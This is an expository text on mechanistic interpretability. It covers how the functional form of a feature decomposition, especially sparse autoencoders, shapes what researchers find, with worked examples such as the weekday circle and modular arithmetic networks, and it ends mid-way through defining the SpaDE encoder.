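# Choosing the functional form of a feature decomposition before interpreting a neural network

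## What a feature decomposition is and what its functional form fixes

A feature decomposition rewrites the numbers inside a neural network as a combination of simpler parts that a person can study one at a time. It is the usual first step in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The step is necessary because developers design the training process, but that process sets the network's weights (millions or billions of fixed numbers), and nothing in the trained network labels which numbers do what.

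Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering an engine or software, and divide it into three steps. The researcher decomposes the network into simpler parts, describes what each part does and how the parts interact, and then tests the description. If a test fails, either the description or the decomposition has to change. It can be hard to tell which, because the researcher can only describe the parts that the decomposition produced.

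### Why single neurons are poor parts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents or computes with, such as the text being in French or a line of code containing a bug.

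Neurons, the single coordinates of an activation, are the obvious parts to try, but a typical neuron in a language model is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Some neurons in image models do come close to representing one feature, such as those that respond to curves of a particular orientation. Training determines which directions carry features, and these directions need not match the coordinate axes, which are fixed by the architecture. Sharkey and colleagues point out that larger units such as attention heads, the components that move information between positions, are polysemantic too, and that some representations seem to spread over several layers.

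Researchers disagree about what counts as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first was any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would qualify as readily as "cat". The second was any property that humans understand, but a network that predicts protein folding may well use chemical structure that no human has noticed yet. The third, which they loosely adopted, was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they acknowledged that this is slightly circular. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still listed the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions.

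### Directions and superposition

If neurons are the wrong axes, other directions in activation space may be the right ones. Under the linear representation hypothesis, concepts are directions that combine by addition, so an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that older language systems assigned to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also give a computational reason to expect linear representations. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, whereas a more complicated encoding would take more layers to decode.

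In a 2024 post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah separates the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features add together and that a more intense feature is a longer vector. Olah considers the second much deeper. Most existing methods can adapt if some features turn out to need several dimensions, but a great many questions reopen if features do not add and scale. Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have linear representations, from a strong version, that all do. The weak version has a good deal of evidence behind it, while they report that the strong version is false for some models.

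A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model has more than d features to represent. The superposition hypothesis is that the network stores the extra features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with d. Because they overlap slightly, each active feature also looks like a faint activation of others. This interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

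Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small network. It compresses five synthetic features into two numbers, then reconstructs the five by applying the transpose of the same matrix, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero (ReLU). When all the features are active most of the time, the network represents the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represents all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds about 0.31 of its strength to each neighbour's reconstruction, and a negative bias followed by the ReLU can remove a signal of that size. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

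Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, study the same kind of recovery for features that are either on or off. They prove that, for well-spread directions, one linear step and a ReLU identify the active features whenever their number is at most of the order of the square root of d. If the active features are drawn at random and recovery need only succeed with high probability, the limit rises to the order of d divided by the logarithm of the total number of features. These results show that superposition is workable in an idealised model, but leave open whether a given network uses it.

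### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the feature directions of a real network in advance, so researchers fit them to data. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network that takes in an activation x and computes

z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. W is a matrix with many more rows than x has entries, b is a vector of offsets, and g is a function that returns zero or a positive number, in the simplest case ReLU. Each entry of z is a latent. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent by its own column of D, adds the results and adds a constant vector c. The columns of D are the dictionary. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to make the following quantity small on average:

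‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The reconstruction term on the left measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The sparsity term on the right is the sum of the latents, weighted by λ. Training could lower this penalty without changing anything else by shrinking every latent and lengthening its dictionary column to match. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) prevents this by multiplying each latent in the penalty by the length of its column. Fixing the columns at length one also works.

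Templeton and colleagues fitted SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In a random sample of latents from the smallest SAE, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, which suggests that most latents were not just copies of single neurons. The team also judged the latents considerably easier to interpret than neurons.

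A latent is a unit of the fitted tool, and a feature is something in the network. Many papers, this one included, use "feature" for both, which obscures the question of whether each latent matches one feature. When the team enlarged the dictionary, one latent for San Francisco split into two, and in the largest SAE into eleven narrower ones, a pattern called feature splitting. Some of the added latents, such as a group for earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest SAE. But the eleven San Francisco latents represent what one latent represented before, and it is hard to tell from the SAE alone whether the network has one San Francisco feature or eleven.

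### Four choices that make up a functional form

A researcher who uses the SAE equations makes substantial assumptions before looking at any data. The functional form of a decomposition is the kind of expression it may use, and four choices determine it.

The first choice is what to decompose. An SAE decomposes activations, which are the inputs and outputs of the network's mechanisms, while the weights implement those mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues consider it a limitation of SAEs that they don't describe the mechanisms, so finding out how one layer's latents produce the next layer's takes further analysis. The alternative is to decompose the weights directly.

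The functional form also fixes the shape of each part. In an SAE, each part is a direction with a weight that cannot go below zero, which makes it a ray from the origin. A part could also be a curve or a subspace, a flat region of two or more dimensions in which a feature moves freely. Allowing larger parts requires a rule for when to use them, because any two directions span a plane that could be called a single part. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two pieces that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent pieces, and breeds of dog might be pieces that exclude one another. A feature counts as truly multi-dimensional only if it cannot be split in either way.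 Real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with two scores for how reducible a feature is.

The rule of combination is how the parts make up the whole, and nearly every current method adds them. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) surveys other proposals for how a network might combine feature vectors to represent relationships, and argues that the success of feature vectors is incomplete without an answer to that question. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a network stores two numbers between 0 and 1 as one by keeping only the first decimal digit of the first and writing the digits of the second after it, so that 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.352. No weighted sum of directions describes this well. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks do this widely, because it is probably hard to learn and later layers would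 have to unpack the number before computing with it.

The last choice is the penalty, which ranks the many decompositions that can rebuild the same activations. It may increase with the total of the weights, as above, with the number of active latents, or with the number of active groups of latents. The penalty can determine how many parts the decomposition produces, though researchers often treat it as a technical setting.

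### Seven weekdays on a circle

For example, suppose that a network represents the days of the week in a plane, as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius one. Monday lies at 0 degrees, Tuesday at 51.4, Wednesday at 102.9 and so on. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week in circular order in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

A dictionary can reconstruct the seven points with seven directions, one for each day, of which exactly one is active at a time. An SAE encoder can do this because the dot product of two neighbouring days is 0.62, so a latent that computes ReLU(2.66 × dot product − 1.66) returns 1 for its own day and 0 for the other six.

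Three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, are also enough if the weights are non-negative and at most two are active at once. Tuesday is then 1.07 times the direction at 0 degrees plus 0.90 times the direction at 120. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three directions for red, green and blue, and note that under these restrictions each point has only one set of weights. Without the restrictions, the weights would not be unique. The three directions sum to zero, so if all three could be active, adding the same amount to every weight would not move the point.

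The decomposition can instead use a single two-dimensional block, a pair of perpendicular axes that switch on and off together. In this block, Tuesday has the coordinates (0.62, 0.78).

| Decomposition | Parts | Active per day | Average total weight | Squared error on the seven days | Squared error halfway between two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven directions | 7 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.19 |
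| Three directions | 3 | 1 or 2 | 1.64 | 0 | 0 |
| One block | 1 | 1 | 1.00 (length of the vector in the block) | 0 | 0 |

All three decompositions reconstruct the seven days with zero error, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer one over another. Yet depending on which one they used, a researcher would report seven features, three, or one, and would describe a feature as a detector for a day such as Tuesday, a direction that stands for no particular day, or a position in a weekly cycle.

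The sparsity term does favour one of the two sets of directions, but this preference comes from the penalty rather than from anything in the network. When non-negative weights on directions of length one add up to a vector of length one, the weights must total at least 1, and they total exactly 1 only if a single direction has all the weight. An SAE with seven latents available therefore has the lowest penalty when it gives each day its own latent. Engels and colleagues make the same point about two-dimensional features in general. Two latents could span the plane, but both would have to be active together, and the penalty pushes training towards many latents that each cover a small part of it. If the block is penalised by the length of the vector it contributes, its penalty equals that of the seven directions. If the penalty is on the size of the dictionary instead, the seven directions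 are penalised most.

Different data can help choose between the versions, but only to a limited extent. Anthropic suggests asking where "midnight on Tuesday" falls. If the network places it between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one continuous feature over a set of separate ones. In the example, the seven-direction version rebuilds a point halfway between two days with a squared error of 0.19, while the three-direction and block versions rebuild it exactly. But that error comes from the rule that only one direction may be active. If two may be active, weights of 0.55 on each neighbour remove it. An exact fit by the three directions or the block also doesn't show that the days form a circle, since both can rebuild any point in the plane, including the centre.

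The same ambiguity appears in a working model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, decides when to break a line of text, which requires tracking how many characters the line already holds. They could describe that count in four ways: as ten latents, each active over its own range of values; as a six-dimensional subspace; as a single curve twisting through that subspace; or as the outputs of 150 trained classifiers, one for each possible count. They treat all four as views of one object and use each where it is convenient. The latents helped them explore the model, the subspace was best for experiments that alter the count, and the curve made it easier to see how the model builds the representation and compares it with the line width. They could draw the curve, however, because they already knew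 which quantity to look for, and they warn that this becomes difficult for concepts that are harder to parametrise.

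## Whether to decompose first or start from a theory

All three decompositions of the weekday circle rebuild the days exactly, so a researcher needs another reason to choose one. The decompose-first approach is to fit a general-purpose decomposition, such as an SAE, and interpret the resulting parts. The theory-first approach is to form a hypothesis about how the network represents the days, then choose a decomposition that could test it.

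Researchers define this distinction slightly differently. Sharkey and colleagues contrast reverse engineering, which looks for the roles of a network's components, with concept-based interpretability, which starts with a role and looks for components that fill it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "where-then-what", in which a researcher finds the relevant part of the network and then works out which algorithm it runs, from "what-then-where", in which a researcher proposes an algorithm and then searches the network for it.

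### The two procedures

A researcher who decomposes first usually works as follows:

1. Record the network's activations on a large and varied set of inputs.
2. Fit a decomposition that assumes nothing about the subject matter of those inputs.
3. Describe each part from the inputs on which it is active.
4. Change or remove parts, and check that the output changes as the descriptions predict.

A researcher who starts from a theory works in this order:

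1. Propose an algorithm or structure that the network might use, given the task, the architecture or earlier results.
2. Derive what the activations or weights would look like if the network used it.
3. Search the network for a match.
4. Intervene on the matching part, and check that the network responds as the hypothesis predicts.

Theory-first work often intervenes by swapping activations between runs of the network. Suppose the proposed algorithm has an intermediate variable, such as whether at least one of two inputs is true. The researcher runs the network twice, on different inputs, and copies the activations that supposedly hold this variable from one run into the other. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output does when the variable changes.

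Neither order leads to a unique answer, at least in very small networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. When they decomposed the network first, they found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, each with an average of about 536 consistent readings as logic gates. When they started from candidate algorithms, they tested two and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different places. The smaller number doesn't show that starting from a theory is safer, because they tested only two of the 56 algorithms their search procedure lists for a network of this depth. In further experiments with networks of various sizes, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several tasks at once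 reduced the number of explanations, which gives some hope for larger models, but Méloux and colleagues argue that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale.

They also point out that researchers have no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. A researcher who starts from a theory can only find algorithms that somebody has already thought of, and the argument for decomposing first starts from this limitation.

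### The case for decomposing first

Networks often solve problems in ways people would not expect. Sharkey and colleagues describe image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide rather than their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone who looks only for human concepts in such models may miss the concepts that matter, as with the protein-folding network mentioned earlier.

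Their other example, modular addition, is the best-understood case in the field. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, in the same way that moving a clock hand forward five hours from nine brings it to two. The algorithm has four steps:

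1. The embedding, which assigns a vector to each input number, represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. The middle layers combine the two inputs using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct.
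4. The output layer adds up these scores over several frequencies, and the highest total wins.

The network in the main experiment used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs several because a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 lies 112/113 of a full turn from the correct answer, so it scores 0.998 and the correct answer scores 1. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and this wrong answer about 1.4.

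The first evidence for this algorithm was that activations throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the input numbers increased. Nanda and colleagues then applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves. Only six frequencies were substantially present in the embedding, and later layers made significant use of five of them. Removing those five reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

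Sharkey and colleagues cite this as a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. Anyone who had started with a list of likely algorithms would probably have included carrying and subtraction but not the circle. But the case only partly supports decomposing first, because a Fourier transform gives a simple result only when the pattern repeats at regular intervals, and the visible periodicity was a reason to expect that. An SAE fitted to the same activations might have covered each circle with many separate latents, as in the weekday example, which would have made the rule for adding angles hard to see.

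Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make a newer argument for decomposing first in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They sort the successes and failures of SAEs and observe that the failures occur when the researcher already knows the concept. They review a test by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the model's own activations. This is unsurprising, because a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activation it came from. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that prompting a model steers it towards a given concept better than an SAE does. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

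In all the successes that Peng and colleagues list, researchers were searching for a concept they could not name in advance. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied a language model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed this. When the same model added 36 and 59, one active latent represented a final digit of 5 and another represented sums of roughly 40 and roughly 50. Movva and colleagues had earlier used an SAE to generate hypotheses about which headlines attract readers, and these held up better than hypotheses from prompting a language model or from topic models. Errors in the latents also do less harm in this kind of work, because once a latent has suggested a concept, the researcher can label the data for that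 concept directly and stop using the latent.

This is good evidence that SAEs can narrow down a long list of candidates, but weaker evidence that they can find concepts nobody would guess. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have picked it out as the answer to their question, so it may be as familiar as surprise in a headline. They also define concepts by descriptions in ordinary language, so their argument doesn't cover concepts that people have no words for.

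### The case for starting from a theory

Modular multiplication shows how the wrong form can mislead. Earlier researchers applied the usual Fourier transform to networks trained on this task and found all frequencies present, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) started from group theory, the mathematics of operations such as addition and multiplication. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁹. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps modulo 7, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 4 × 5 is 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

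If the network used this shortcut, its embedding would look periodic once the researcher sorted the numbers by exponent instead of by size. Nguyen compared the two orders on the same trained network, with a score that is 0 when energy is spread evenly over the frequencies and 1 when it is fully concentrated:

| | Sorted by size | Sorted by exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding | 0.07 | 0.58 |
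| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Sorting does not alter the network, so the structure was already there. It looked like noise because the analysis used the wrong coordinates. However, the study is a workshop paper by one author, and its main evidence is that the patterns match. It doesn't include a removal test like the one that confirmed the algorithm for addition. Nguyen found the same mechanism for ten different primes, but only in about 80% of training runs with different random starting points.

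Nguyen also had the rare advantage of studying a network with a single task whose mathematics was already known. For language models, the theory has to come from somewhere else, and Sharkey and colleagues consider the existing foundations weak. They are unsure whether superposition accurately describes networks or is only a useful picture. Researchers have also studied how networks store features in superposition much more than how networks compute with those features.

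A theory can start from what the network is able to compute with. An activation contains traces of many facts about the input, and a flexible enough classifier can extract facts that no later layer could use. Such a classifier could recover the two numbers packed into 0.352 more easily than the next layer could use them. A tool can also miss structure that later layers do use. A theory-first researcher therefore asks what the next layer can use and searches only for structure of that kind. SAEs already contain a simple version of this idea, since a single neuron can compute a projection onto a direction followed by a ReLU.

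Current theory also does not explain how features are arranged. Superposition, for example, does not explain why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. With seven perfectly described latents, one for each day, a researcher could identify which day the text mentions, but a later layer that computes the next day may depend on their order. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs treat an activation as an unordered bag of features. This could be a fundamental problem if understanding a network requires knowing the position of every feature relative to all others. If only the relations between neighbours matter, the approach may still work.

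A better account of this arrangement could develop in three ways:

- **Separate explanations.** Researchers might explain the weekday circle in one way and other shapes in others, without finding a general rule. A list of common shapes would still help them choose a decomposition.
- **A supplement to superposition.** Features would remain directions, and a new theory would explain where the directions lie. One candidate is a tree based on feature splitting, with each broad latent as the parent of the narrower ones, but a tree cannot explain a circle.
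- **A replacement for superposition.** The directions that SAEs find might be side effects of a different organisation. For example, suppose that a network stored cities by latitude and longitude. Cities are clustered, so an SAE could learn a latent for the San Francisco Bay Area and another for the Ruhr, and people would find both easy to interpret, although the space has only two coordinates.

If SAEs only need a supplement, researchers could keep them and add a description of how the latents are arranged. Replacing them would require a different functional form. The success of SAEs so far does not show which is more likely, because a good replacement would also have to explain why SAEs work as well as they do.

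Researchers can work towards such an account in four main ways. They can study the arrangement of latents in large SAEs, which gives evidence about the models they care about, but only through the SAE's own form. They can establish a particular structure in a language model by other means, then fit an SAE to see how the SAE represents that structure. They can take apart small networks for which they know the right answer, such as a network trained to imitate a logic circuit. This lets them resolve disagreements about a method by comparing its output with the known answer, although the findings may not carry over to language models. Or they can work on the theory directly and borrow from other fields, as the superposition hypothesis draws on the study of sparse signals.

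### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher who works on SAEs, criticises the decompose-first programme in detail in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He examines two assumptions that often appear together. The first is the strong linear representation hypothesis, that all or nearly all features are directions. The second is that each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand without looking at the rest of the network. If both hold, a long enough list of latents completely describes the model. Smith is unsure how many researchers would defend this view outright, but some have proposed making AI systems safe by listing all their features and checking each one, which depends on this view being correct.

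Smith first questions the idea of a single meaning. "Dog" seems to be a simple concept, but it could also be a combination of breeds, and nothing determines which a network should use. Some variables may have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter that corresponds to nothing in its input or output, so a researcher will struggle to describe the counter by looking at the inputs that activate it. Meaning can also depend on context. In small language models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one type of sentence, although their most strongly activating inputs suggested something narrower.

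He also questions whether a network needs to explicitly represent everything it knows. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he distinguishes explicit representations from tacit ones, which exist only in how a system behaves. A chess-playing network probably represents the board somewhere, but it may have no feature for the rule that governs knights. Many small circuits could together produce legal knight moves. The chess program AlphaZero sometimes prefers a move because a deep search of possible continuations favoured it, and in those cases no internal variable represents the reason. If much of a network's knowledge is tacit, then circuits are more basic than features, which are sometimes only by-products of circuits, and listing features is the wrong way to start.

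The AlphaZero example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but not that language models have much of it. AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure built around its network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. The strong hypothesis is also difficult to test. One commenter pointed out that current techniques cannot distinguish a network whose features aren't directions from one whose directions mean nothing to humans. Smith agreed that such tests are hard to design, and added that the strong hypothesis seems to predict a true set of features that a wide enough SAE would settle on. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

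Part of the disagreement is about the word "feature". Smith describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and shape, or nine, one for each combination. With enough latents, it could have one for every picture in the data. All of these may reproduce the activations well. The nine combinations could be useful for testing, because software testers also divide inputs into classes and try examples from each. However, if the data contained no green triangles, we could work out what the network does with one only from the six-part description. It is therefore better to ask whether the parts suit a particular use than whether an SAE has found "the features", which is too vague. Researchers have most clearly identified the steps a network really uses in small networks trained on tasks like modular addition.

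Defenders of decomposing first respond to calls for better theory by arguing that science often makes progress with poorly defined concepts. Sharkey and colleagues accept that confused concepts can be useful in practice. Smith similarly concedes that SAEs need only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, together with superposition, and he continues to work on them.

The other reply is that theory had not delivered much. Sharkey and colleagues think that explanations of why networks generalise to inputs they did not see in training are a promising source of better decompositions. As of January 2025, though, such theories had either not produced mathematical objects that interpretability researchers could easily use, or nobody had successfully connected them to interpretability methods. Examples include singular learning theory and the neural tangent kernel, two mathematical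 accounts of how networks learn. Nguyen's sorting by exponents, from 2026, is a usable object, but it comes from the mathematics of one task rather than a general theory of learning. According to *The Story So Far*, a popular account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers have also abandoned the hope of one technique that works everywhere.

### Alternating between the two

Researchers can alternate between decomposition and theory. They choose a provisional form, look at the result, and use what the form explains badly to choose the next one. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle this way. They began with SAEs, then grouped latents that pointed in similar directions and plotted each group. Although the SAE's form did not include circles, its output suggested one.

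Research on modular arithmetic went through several such rounds. After the result for addition, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) noted in *A Toy Model of Universality* that Fourier transforms are specific to that task. They proposed a broader algorithm in which the network represents each group element as a matrix and combines elements by multiplying their matrices, and applied it to permutations as well as addition. Zhong and colleagues (2023) then found that different training settings can produce a different mechanism for addition itself. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) responded with a single abstract account intended to cover the known mechanisms, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*.

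A researcher can learn from a poor result only by considering that the form may be wrong. When the usual Fourier transform showed every frequency in the multiplication networks, either the networks had no simple structure or the transform was wrong for the task. It was impossible to tell which from the spectrum alone, without trying a new form. Revising the form is also risky, because a researcher who tries enough forms will eventually find one that fits, and the decomposition may reflect little more than the assumptions built into it. It is safer to settle on a revised form and then test it on networks or inputs that weren't used to revise it, as Nguyen did with other primes.

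Prior knowledge is the most obvious guide to where to begin. If the task has known mathematics, as modular multiplication does, deriving the expected structure takes little work and may reveal patterns that are hard to see with a general tool. A researcher who knows only which quantity to look for, such as the length of a line of text, can still use it to guide the search. If the researcher has no idea what the model represents, it makes sense to fit an SAE first and treat its latents as tentative hypotheses.

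The consequences of missing a feature matter too. Smith distinguishes searching for examples from searching for guarantees. An auditor who wants to find out whether a model ever represents deception can learn a lot from one well-tested latent, even if the dictionary misses other features. Certifying that a model has no dangerous features requires an argument that the decomposition could have shown every feature that matters, and an SAE does not supply one. Its latents also depend on the text used to fit it. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs fitted to ordinary training text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs fitted to chat conversations have them. Starting from a theory does not provide the guarantee either, because a hypothesis about one mechanism leaves the others unexamined.

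The choice also depends on what the explanation is for. Researchers who want to detect a concept they can already name may not need a decomposition, since a simple classifier on the activations often works as well. Those who want to generate hypotheses can use latents that don't match the network's own units, as long as they check each hypothesis separately. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model can accept several incompatible explanations, provided that they all work. But a researcher who wants to know how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs needs to know which explanation is right, because two decompositions that give the same predictions on all the available data can give different ones on new inputs.

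## Reading the assumptions built into sparse autoencoders

Every sparse autoencoder (SAE) contains assumptions about how a network represents concepts, although researchers often fit one because they have no theory of this. Versions of the SAE differ mainly in the function g, which turns the encoder's linear output into latents. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show how to work out from g which arrangements of concepts an SAE can represent. In their experiments, a concept is a group of activations with the same label, such as the activations for all verb tokens.

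### The encoder as a projection

The encoder first computes v = Wx + b, which gives each latent a score. In the common SAEs, g then finds the point nearest to v in a fixed set S:

g(v) = the point π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

This operation projects the scores onto the nearest point in S, the set of all combinations of latents that the encoder may output. The choice of S therefore introduces the first assumptions. For ReLU, S contains all vectors without negative entries, so the projection replaces each negative score with zero. TopK also limits the number of non-zero entries to k, so it keeps only the k largest positive scores. JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. It is a sum of two projections, but the same analysis applies.

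Suppose three latents have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and −0.4. The last row of the table shows sparsemax, a less common function that matters later.

| Function | Permitted outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No negative entries | (0.9, 0.6, 0) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.7 | Each entry is zero or above 0.7 | (0.9, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 1 | No negative entries, at most one non-zero | (0.9, 0, 0) |
| Sparsemax | No negative entries, total of exactly 1 | (0.65, 0.35, 0) |

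JumpReLU and TopK give the same result on these scores. If the second score rose to 0.8, JumpReLU would keep both latents, while TopK would still keep one.

Training an SAE is therefore an optimisation problem with two levels. The outer level is the search for the dictionary and encoder weights that minimise reconstruction error plus penalty. The inner level is the projection, which determines the latents for each activation. Sparse coding, the older method that SAEs approximate, has only the outer level, so its latents can take whatever non-negative values give the lowest loss, whereas an SAE's latents are limited to values that a single encoder layer can compute.

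Because of this restriction, no ReLU encoder can compute the three-direction decomposition of the weekday circle, even though the decoder could use it. The latent for the direction at 0 degrees would have to equal 1 on Monday, 1.07 on Tuesday and Sunday, and 0.34 on Wednesday and Saturday. Where a ReLU latent is positive, its value changes linearly with the activation, so it would have to equal 1.07 at the midpoint of Tuesday and Sunday. But that point lies between Monday and the midpoint of Wednesday and Saturday, so the latent's value there would also have to be between 0.34 and 1.

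### From the encoder to the shape of a concept

The receptive field of a latent is the region of activation space in which the latent is active. For one latent to represent one concept, its receptive field must include that concept's activations and exclude all others. Working out the receptive field therefore shows what concepts must look like for the SAE to succeed.

A ReLU latent is active wherever w·x + b > 0, where w is the latent's row of W. This region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU changes the condition to w·x + b > θ, which only moves the boundary. Both kinds of SAE therefore need concepts to be linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can separate each one from the rest. Suppose a network represents low, medium and high temperatures as three points along one direction. A half-space can contain the low or the high point alone,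 but any half-space that contains the medium point also contains at least one of the others.

A TopK latent is active if its score is among the k largest. If the encoder has no separate bias for each latent, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged. Each latent's receptive field is then a set of wedges spreading out from the origin, so concepts have to differ in angle to activate different latents. All three temperatures would activate the same latents, only at different strengths. TopK also uses the same k for every input. A concept whose activations vary in m independent directions generally needs about m active latents, so a single k suits all concepts only if they have similar intrinsic dimensions.

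The conclusion about angles depends on which biases the encoder has. Hindupur and colleagues analyse a TopK encoder whose only bias shifts the whole activation, which moves the tip of the wedges. Some implementations also give each latent its own bias. If that bias is −‖w‖²/2, where w is the latent's row of W, the k highest scores belong to the k rows nearest to the activation, and the SAE separates concepts by distance instead. *SplInterp* (2025) shows more generally that the regions on which a TopK SAE is linear form a power diagram, which divides space by distance to a set of centres, with a separate adjustment for each centre. Two SAEs with the same method name can therefore make different assumptions about how concepts are separated.

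Linear separability is also necessary only if a single latent has to represent the concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give exact conditions in terms of the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains a set of points. One ReLU latent can separate a concept if the concept's convex hull does not meet the convex hull of everything else. Several latents can separate it together, with the concept counted as present only when all are active, if no other activation lies in or right up against the concept's hull. Two latents can separate medium temperature this way, one active for anything above low and the other for anything below high. No number of latents combined this way can separate a concept that forms a ring around another concept. These results show which concepts suitable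 encoder weights could separate, but training may not find those weights.

In a shorter account of their work, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), Hindupur and colleagues write that a latent will never activate for a concept outside the bounds of its encoder. Their equations support a weaker claim. A half-space can include a concept that isn't linearly separable, but it will include other concepts too, so the latent will activate for the concept but be hard to interpret.

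### SpaDE, an encoder designed from stated assumptions

Hindupur and colleagues argue that concepts in real models break these assumptions. Some concepts are not linearly separable, such as "onion" features, which differ in magnitude instead of direction. Concepts also differ in intrinsic dimension. Truth may need one direction, while the days of the week need two and refusal behaviour seems to have several. They also cite circular features as evidence against linear separability, but the weekday circle does not support this, since a ReLU latent can single out each of the seven days. The circle would be evidence only if the concept were "a day of the week" and something else lay inside the circle.

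ReLU and JumpReLU can handle different dimensions, because the number of active latents can vary, but they need flat boundaries. TopK has more flexible boundaries and a fixed number of active latents. Hindupur and colleagues wanted both kinds of flexibility, so they designed the Sparsemax Distance Encoder (SpaDE):

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

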